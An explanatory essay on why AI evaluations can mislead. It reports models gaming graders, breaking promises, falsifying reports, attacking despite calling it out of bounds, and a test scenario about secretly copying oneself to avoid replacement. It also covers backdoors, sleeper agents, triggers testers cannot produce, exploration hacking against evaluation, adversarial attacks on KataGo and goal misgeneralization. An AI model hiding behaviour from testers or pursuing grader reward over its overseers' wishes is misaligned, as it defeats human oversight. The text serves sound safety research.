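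The benchmark therefore understated models' ability when it rejected correct fixes and overstated it when it rewarded memorized ones. We can't assume these errors cancel out. Near the top of the scale, a model could gain points by remembering more fixes without becoming a better programmer. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

When a test measures a dangerous ability such as hacking, a score that is too high may lead the company to take precautions it doesn't need, while a score that is too low may lead it to release a model it should have held back. On tests of good conduct, a score that is too high is the more dangerous error, because a model that has memorized the approved answers to a published safety test looks safer than it is.

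### One prompt in a trillion

Fresh questions prevent memorized answers from inflating a score, but they are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one prompt out of 10<sup>12</sup>. A tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random has a 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> chance of including that prompt. If users sent 100 million random prompts a day, the harmful response would appear about once every 27 years. But anyone who knows the prompt can use it whenever they like, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to the danger.

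A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input, called its *trigger*. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can give a classifier a backdoor that no tester with realistic computing power could find by trying inputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. For some simple kinds of model, the tester couldn't find the backdoor even with full access to the parameters.

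In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to behave well unless a trigger was present, then tested whether standard safety training would remove this backdoor. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against attacks that testers had found could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. But because the researchers trained the models to misbehave, the experiment can't show how often such behavior would arise by itself. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger discusses whether the trained models are a good model of deception that nobody planted.

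Even a compact rule can contain a rare exception. Picking out one prompt among 10<sup>12</sup> takes only about 40 bits, and a failure rate of 0.74%, the limit for a 100-bit rule, would still allow more than 7 billion prompts on which the model fails. An evaluator has to know the rule itself to rule out an exception, and a compact mechanism makes that easier. Anyone who reads the town's rule of thumb can see that it makes no exception for the hospital, but they would have to check all 99 routes that end there to establish the same thing about the table.

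Testers can't produce some triggers. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) takes an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a single multiplication would verify them. A model could therefore behave well until its input contained those primes, and no tester could write that input.

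A researcher who looked inside such a model might find a part that multiplies numbers from the input and compares the result with RSA-2048. That would be alarming even though the researcher couldn't trigger it. Hubinger uses this artificial example to make the general point that a model disposed to misbehave only in real use could treat every input as a test until it received very strong evidence to the contrary, which testers may be unable to fake.

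### Inputs unlike the tests

Every limit calculated so far applies only to inputs like the tested ones. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never included, and the model fails on half of these. It can pass any number of tests and still fail on 0.5% of real requests, which is 500,000 failures a day for a model that gets 100 million requests a day.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that many safety tests have this problem. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In one, the model is a babysitter who has to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. According to the paper, such tests lack *construct validity*, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. A personality questionnaire, for example,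 has construct validity only if people who score as extraverted also behave that way in real life.

They compare two versions of the same situation. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its developers will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must say whether it would. In the other, an AI agent in a real office would get many chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and an email that mentions a new model. Nobody would tell it that this was a moral choice or offer it two options. It would have to work out what was going on, and it could act by running commands instead of choosing an answer.

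An evaluator who infers an agent's conduct from a questionnaire has to assume that the differences in inputs and in ways of acting don't matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find this assumption implausible but say that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. The assumption clearly failed in the AISI experiments, where Mythos 5 usually called its attack out of bounds when asked but attacked anyway.

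### Abilities that a test misses

Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games. Players must work out for themselves what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, and a model gets 100% if it matches or beats the human standard on every level.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model it tried scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). People could easily have concluded that these models couldn't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

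By July the record was still only 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score partly to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarize old material instead of deleting it.

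In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues use a harness that has the model write a program simulating the game, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The table shows how much the harness affected two models' scores. The published games are demonstration games that anyone can play.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
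|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Published | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Published | Keeps reasoning, summarizes old material | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Published | Has the model write and test a simulation | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | Keeps reasoning, summarizes old material | 99.9% |

The 95.4% is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues let the model retry, with more reasoning, any game on which it scored below 80, and counted the better result. But most of the difference must come from the harness, since the model's parameters were the same in all three rows.

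GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness. It scored 62.7% in September, while Sol scored 7.8% on unpublished games in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the GPT-6.2 models, which followed in November, at 100%, but doesn't specify the harness.

A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with that harness. This matters when testing for dangerous abilities because someone may later build better software around the same model. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated it.

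ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes how Astra played. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in which order. With a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote search programs and planners for individual games. The notes are better evidence of a world model than the score alone, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does.

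A model can't have memorized solutions to unpublished games, but it might succeed at them because it practiced on similar ones. The news site The Decoder reports a test of this possibility. Anthropic's Opus 5 improved greatly over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but far less on a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common game mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits a model trained on games of that genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

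### When behavior counts as evidence

Some critics conclude more broadly from such cases that good performance is no evidence that an AI system has a general mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think it could have one. They point out that people readily see minds in machines, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for example, argue that a system trained only on text lacks *grounding*, a connection between words and the things they refer to. They therefore don't count even very good answers from such a system as evidence that it understands language.

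Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that the critics' rule leads to absurd results. The rule matters for AI risk because safety evaluators look for abilities such as deception and planning, and under this rule they might learn nothing from their tests. In one early case, the testing organization METR reported that GPT-4 had deceived a person it hired online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had guided the model through much of the task.

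Rushing turns the rule into statements about probability. Take a system that may or may not understand language, may or may not have grounding, and passes or fails a test. The critics' view then has four parts:

1. If we know nothing about grounding, the test result doesn't change the probability that the system understands.
2. If the system has grounding, passing makes understanding more likely.
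3. If it lacks grounding, failing makes understanding less likely.
4. If it passes, learning that it has grounding makes understanding more likely.

Each statement seems reasonable from the critics' point of view, but made-up numbers show what the statements imply together. The table gives the probability that the system understands in each case.

| Test result | With grounding | Without grounding |
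|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 20% |
| Fail | 60% | 10% |

Suppose that the overall probability of understanding is 30%. By the first statement, it must stay at 30% whatever the test result. After a pass, the probability of understanding is 80% with grounding and 20% without it, so the probability of grounding must be about 17% (0.17 × 80% + 0.83 × 20% ≈ 30%). After a failure, those figures are 60% and 10%, so the probability of grounding must be 40% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%). Someone who accepts the four statements must therefore think that a system is more likely to have grounding if it fails the test, even if the system is a trash can that didn't answer our questions. Rushing proves that this happens with any numbers that satisfy the four statements.

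Passing a test makes understanding more likely whether or not the model has grounding. The overall probability of understanding can therefore stay the same only if passing also makes grounding less likely.

The critics might instead say that behavior is very weak evidence of understanding, rather than no evidence. In the example, suppose that half of all systems pass, and that a pass raises the probability of understanding from 30% to 31%. A failure then lowers it to 29%. The probability of grounding is still only 18% after a pass, compared with 38% after a failure. To avoid the absurd result, a pass would have to raise the probability of understanding above about 36%, which is no longer a negligible change. The only alternative is that nearly every system would pass, but the critics don't believe that sophisticated behavior is common.

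This refutes a general rule against behavioral evidence, but someone with strong reasons to think that a particular model lacks grounding can remain doubtful after it passes a test, as long as the result makes them somewhat less doubtful. The critics' warning about human judges also remains valid, because a judge's impression that a chatbot understands is different evidence from the chatbot's answers to a carefully designed test.

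Rushing recommends listing the mechanisms that might have produced the behavior, then judging how likely each one is and how likely each would be to produce it. The new math problems were useful evidence because a model that could solve such problems and a model that had memorized the answers would both do well on GSM8k, but only the first would do well on the new set. A test result is evidence about untested inputs to the extent that it helps us choose between mechanisms that would handle those inputs differently.

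Surprising behavior should also change our theories of what AI systems can do. Gary Marcus, another critic Rushing discusses, argued in 2018 that neural networks lacked the symbolic representations needed to handle truly new situations. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra builds symbolic world models and takes this as support for his long-held view that AI needs them. But he says the key open question is how robust this ability is, and that without knowing more about how the system works, he feels less confident about what it can do and what risks it poses.

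### Testing what the developers understand

Rushing sets aside models that deliberately deceive their testers. Hubinger considers such models the main problem, because a model that knows it is being tested can give whatever answer the testers hope for. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he asks what evaluators must assume to trust each kind of test.

| What the evaluators do | What they have to assume | What they can measure |
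|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model doesn't adapt its answers to the test | Ability or conduct |
| Train it on the task with rewards, then test it | It doesn't avoid the actions that would earn rewards | Mainly ability |
| Train it on example solutions, then test it | It can't manipulate its own training | Ability |
| Assess how well its developers understand it | Not yet known | Conduct |

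The second and third methods work because training makes it hard to hide an ability. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could answer expert questions about biological weapons. They train it on half the questions, with the correct answers, and test it on the rest. If it gives wrong answers on purpose during training, the training pushes it toward the right ones.

A model trained with rewards instead of example answers could escape this pressure by never trying the actions that would succeed, since training can't reward actions the model never takes. Hubinger calls this *exploration hacking*. To resist training on example answers, a model would have to predict and control how training changed its own parameters, which Hubinger thinks would be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

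Good conduct is easier to fake. A deceptive model that behaves well in training gets the same reward as an honest one, so training doesn't push it to reveal its deception. It also doesn't help to train a model to behave well and then test it, because evaluators want to know how it behaves by default.

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) therefore proposes testing developers as well as their models. Developers would have to show that they understand what kind of model training produced and why. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger would keep behavioral tests, partly because they might catch the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study. He doesn't insist on mechanistic interpretability, since developers might gain this understanding another way.

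The difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure such understanding, and Hubinger finds a weakness in each method he considers:

- **Checking an explanation by interfering with the model.** The developers say which parts of the model matter for a behavior, and researchers scramble the others to see whether the behavior survives. But developers could pass by claiming that every part matters. A commenter mentioned work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that penalizes long explanations to prevent this.
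- **Auditing games.** Researchers use their tools to find differences among a large set of models. This tests the tools, but doesn't show that anyone understands the particular model a company wants to release.
- **Predicting how the model will behave in new situations.** Developers could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one. And success on situations that researchers can test may not carry over to a situation that they can't create, such as an input containing the factors of RSA-2048.

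The last weakness is the most serious because evaluators who check the developers' understanding on a sample of ordinary inputs again learn only about inputs of that kind. Hubinger concludes that the standard has to cover the worst case instead of the average one. This is easy for the town's rule of thumb, since anyone can read the whole rule and work out where it will fail. But researchers can so far explain only a small share of what happens inside a language model. In March 2026, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young still judged that practically all useful safety assessments were behavioral.

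In comments on his own post, Hubinger suggests two more modest tests. In the first, developers would show that they can remove an unwanted behavior solely by taking data out of the training set, which would require them to know what the model learned from each part of it. Actually doing this would be too expensive, because they would have to retrain the model each time. In the second, developers would have to explain every failure after it happened. Explaining all past failures would show a good deal of understanding, but this standard is safe only as long as each new failure is small enough to recover from.

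## How each kind of competence fails in unfamiliar situations

The mechanism behind a new failure affects how much harm it does and whether anyone notices it in time. The town's systems give an idea of what to expect.

A lookup table has no entry for a junction that opened last week. It may return nothing, which at least alerts the driver, or it may return the nearest entry and send the driver to the wrong corner. Either failure is accidental, and nothing in the table makes it worse.

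A rule of thumb gives an answer even where it doesn't hold, so it fails without warning. Such failures can be rare on average and still easy to cause. When one street in the town was closed, the driver with a compass got stranded on only about 0.5% of trips. But an opponent who knows the rule and the trip can strand the driver every time by closing the last stretch of the usual route, because every street still open at the junction next to the destination leads away from it.

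A system that searches an up-to-date map can route around such closures, but it may be heading for the wrong place. Suppose every ambulance trip in its training ended at the hospital, which was also the tallest building in town. The system may have learned to head for the tallest building. If so, when a taller office tower opens, it will take patients there by the fastest open route.

| Mechanism | Expected failure | Kind of harm |
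|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No answer, or the answer to the nearest stored case | Accident |
| Rule of thumb | A confident answer where the rule doesn't hold | Exploitable weakness |
| Search or world model | Effective action toward the wrong goal | Capable pursuit of an unintended end |

Real systems mix these mechanisms, so one system can fail in all three ways. Experiments support parts of the table and complicate others.

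### A superhuman Go program with a simple gap

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, works much like Leela does in chess, with a neural network guiding a hand-written search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started with random parameters and repeatedly played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

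The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the repaired version, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it.

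The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, even though the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move in those games, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo also failed without warning, as we would expect if it relied on a rule of thumb. For most of a game that it went on to lose, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often that estimate dropped only one move before the capture.

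More search helped but didn't solve the problem, probably because the search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, moves that lead to it also get rated well. The search corrects this error only if it extends far enough ahead to reach the capture.

A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs the same way.

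KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested stronger defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had practiced on more ring positions. They also put a version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The attackers in the table differ from row to row, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

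| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, after practice on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, after practice on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

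Each defense worked against the attacks KataGo had practiced on, but a variation could beat it. Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended version. Most of the successful variations still used a ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. People find these differences slight and all the variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea, which human amateurs pick up quickly.

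One possible cause was the type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, link the weakness to positions that must be evaluated across the entire board, and propose adding *transformer* layers, which can relate distant points directly. But changing the network may not be enough, because the ring attack also beat a transformer-based Go program trained by Tseng and colleagues. That program was just short of superhuman strength, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and so rarely encounters unusual strategies.

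The repairs made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, KataGo's failure matches the second row of the table, even though KataGo also searches. Its goal was still to win, but it misjudged the board.

### The right skill and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent's only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places.

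The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the agent's score which goal it had learned. Hubinger's imagined agent that looks for red things instead of doors has the same problem.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a mixture of levels, some with the coin in a random place. The more such levels they included, the less often the agent ignored the coin. Even a few can make a difference. If no levels have a randomly placed coin, an agent that only runs right loses no reward. But suppose 2% of levels have one, and the agent misses half of those coins. It loses 1% of the possible reward, so training can favor an agent that looks for the coin.

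Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), corrected the goal differently. Its agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right, then kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, and still learned to pursue the coin.

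What an agent pursues can also change during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and in a random place in the rest. In the first phase, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. In the second, it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could on the way. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have an agent that collected a lot of cheese but was heading for the top-left region.

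These agents complicate the third row of the table, because "run right" and "go to the top left" are hardly plans. An agent can competently pursue an unintended goal with a simple rule for where to go and a well-learned skill for getting past obstacles. It doesn't need search or a detailed world model, although both would let it get past more kinds of obstacles.

### Narrow lessons that change conduct broadly

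In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* a finished language model, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. In these examples, an assistant wrote code with security holes. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. If the model had only stored its training examples, the fine-tuning would have affected only its code.

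According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The most informative result came from a control in which the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad effect disappeared. The model must therefore have responded to what the examples implied about why someone would write the code.

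The 2026 study tested two explanations. The first is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating. An assistant that quietly writes dangerous code is probably a bad character in other ways, so the model's other answers change too. The second is that training adjusts whatever internal directions help with the code, and some of those directions happen to affect unrelated behavior.

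To find out, the researchers took an open model called Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and identified a set of directions in its activations that represent the kind of character it is playing. These directions existed before any harmful fine-tuning. They then intervened in three ways:

- When they removed these directions from the activations throughout the fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%.
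- When they added the directions to the original model, which had never seen the harmful examples, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.
- When they removed the directions only from the training updates to the parameters, the rate hardly changed, at 26.6%.

The third result counts against at least the simplest form of the side-effect explanation, because blocking those updates should have prevented the damage. But the experiment covered only one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the cause an open question.

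The effect also occurs outside code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing the model's activations toward honesty lowered the rate to 21–24%.

A model might in principle learn the narrow task without changing its behavior elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no convincing case in which a model fitted the examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The narrow training also harmed some answers more than others, and the model's activations on a test question before that training helped predict how badly it would answer the question afterward.

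Emergent misalignment resembles the earlier example, in which training a machine with a stored multiplier on one answer changed all 100 of its answers. A language model's behavior evidently depends partly on something like that multiplier.

This could also help developers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and education. The conversations tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, often under pressure. OpenAI reports evidence that a small amount of this training improves a model's conduct more broadly.

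### What training selects

A model can behave well in many situations for the wrong reason. It might be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it believes that its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards honesty. The two motives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what models believed. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The method has three steps:

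1. Make two copies of a model. Train one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. Train the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
2. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that don't mention these preferences.
3. Compare how often each copy writes code in a given style. If the style follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

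A capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or suspect a test, so the researchers didn't rely on stating them there. They set the two preferences against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

The researchers tested the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

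They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the public versions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. The results changed much less between stages when two of the other parties disagreed.

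The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task finished.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
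|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Differences in percentages are hard to compare near 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues measure the coding styles in *log-odds*, defined as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a rate *p*. On this scale, the gap in the honesty task grew from about 0.7 early in the run to 4.2 late in the run. A tester who saw only the 9% would have called the late version more honest than the early one, yet its honesty depended far more on what it inferred about the grader's preferences.

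Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports, but the increase was small or uncertain on some of the coding tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Why would this tendency grow? Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how a trait spreads, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to training. In its simplest form, with reward in place of reproductive success, it is:

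change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose that half of a model's answers earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, and that flattery appears in 60% of the rewarded answers and 40% of the others. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so if answers became more common in proportion to their reward, flattery would rise from 50% to 60%, even though it was not a grading criterion. In the study's small simulation, traits correlated with reward did spread in this way, although a trait that never appears can't spread.

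The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore another advantage of reward-seeking. An AI can handle each training environment with a skill specific to it, or by working out what the grader rewards. At the extreme, the first approach is a lookup table of good actions for every environment. Whichever approach earns more reward gets used more, and so gets more practice.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. With 10 environments, each specific skill gets up to 1,000 attempts, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. The habit of asking what the grader wants could benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. The post therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, if the habit gives some initial advantage and carries over well between environments. This is close to the argument that training on many different situations favors searchers.

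*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures spread which traits, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. The team checked the framework on different training setups and models.

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training made "run right" a losing strategy, so training could select the intended goal. But adding more training environments would not penalize a model that aims to do whatever the grader rewards, as long as it correctly guesses what the grader will reward in each one, because those rewards determine which strategies lose. Developers would need cases in which the grader detects the motive itself, or some other way of shaping that motive.

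The prediction in *Physics of RL* may still be wrong about real models. The post assumes that skills specific to an environment don't help a reward-seeker, and it calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between environments, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. A variety of environments should favor any broadly useful method, including good reasoning about what users want.

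The evidence from o3 also needs replication. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 findings, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

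Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favor, and that none of them is certain to arise. One possible countermeasure is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions allow the behavior that the grader happens to reward. A model that aims to follow instructions can then score as well as one that aims to satisfy the grader, so training is less likely to favor the second.

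### Is shallow competence safer?

Competence is *shallow* if it works only on inputs much like those in training. On one view, shallow competence makes a model safer because its dangerous abilities will stop working in new situations and its behavior will mostly stay close to its training data, as Millidge expects of amortized optimizers. If an AI tried to take control from people, a gap like KataGo's could let a much weaker opponent beat it.

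The opposite view is that shallow competence is more dangerous, because a model learns good conduct the same way it learns everything else. If its refusals are rules of thumb tied to familiar kinds of request, they will also fail in new situations. A gap like KataGo's would be a serious problem in an AI system that watches for attacks by other AIs.

Both views can be right about different parts of the same model. A new situation is dangerous when the model's abilities carry over to it but its good conduct doesn't. If abilities carry over to a share *a* of new situations and good conduct independently carries over to a share *g*, the dangerous share is *a* × (1 − *g*).

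| Abilities carry over | Good conduct carries over | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% |
| 90% | 30% | 63% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a general answer is unlikely. Making a model's abilities shallower helps if its conduct stays the same, but making both shallower, from 90% to 30%, more than doubles the share of dangerous situations. The table also leaves out the possibility that a dangerous situation may do more damage if the model has deeper abilities.

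It is also a strong assumption that abilities and good conduct fail independently. Suppose each still works in 30% of unfamiliar situations. They might depend on the same familiar cues and fail together, so that no situation is dangerous. Or good conduct might fail in every situation where abilities still work, which would make 30% of situations dangerous.

The experiments so far give some support to the more worrying view. The CoinRun agent still acted skillfully but didn't pursue the intended goal. Mythos 5 could still carry out an attack, and its judgment that the attack was out of bounds didn't stop it. KataGo's skill itself failed, but only against opponents who had worked hard to find a weakness or copied someone who had.

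Emergent misalignment and OpenAI's training on good traits both suggest that conduct can spread well beyond the examples a model learns from. But the o3 results show that conduct that spreads this way can still depend on what the model believes about its grader. Such a model might behave well in completely new situations, then stop once it concluded that nobody was grading it.

To decide between the two views, researchers would have to measure abilities and conduct in the same situations, at increasing distances from the training data. Shallow competence is safer if abilities usually fail before good conduct does, and more dangerous if good conduct usually fails first. Separate averages wouldn't be enough. If abilities fail in 30% of situations and good conduct also fails in 30%, the model could be both capable and badly behaved in anywhere from 0% to 30% of them.

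The situations would also have to include some in which the model believes that its grader rewards bad conduct or that there is no grader. Otherwise a reward-seeker would appear to have deep good conduct. To find out whether depth itself makes the difference, researchers could train one version of a model on a narrow set of examples and another on a varied set until both score the same on familiar tasks, then compare where each fails.

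*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares models before and after narrow training on eight kinds of misaligned behavior, and also reports their capability, their coherence and how often they refuse. It notes that the usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, can change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and doesn't distinguish bad conduct from a general loss of ability. A model that gives harmful medical advice because it has become worse at medicine calls for a different response from one that has the medical knowledge but gives harmful advice anyway.

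## Consequences for removing dangerous knowledge and forecasting ability

If good conduct can fail while a model's abilities still work, it may be safer to keep the model from ever gaining a dangerous ability. Developers can try to do this by leaving texts about the ability out of the training data, but whether that works depends on how the ability arises. Deleting stored routes stopped the town's lookup table from giving directions to a building, but it didn't stop the system with a map. Even erasing the building's junction from the map might not be enough, because a gap in a regular grid shows where the junction must be.

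### Leaving texts out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The full filter has two steps:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. That was about 92% of them.
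2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that really are about the dangerous subject.

For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the second step and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, 8.4% of the total. One version used the classifier in the final stage, which lowered the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5%.

The researchers tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so a model could do fairly well with a rule of thumb. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers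 saw no loss of ability in subjects outside biology. The filtered models' ignorance also withstood over ten times as much further training on the subject as safeguards added to other models after training.

But the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and use it, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool directly, which limits how much the model adds. A company that runs its own filtered model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

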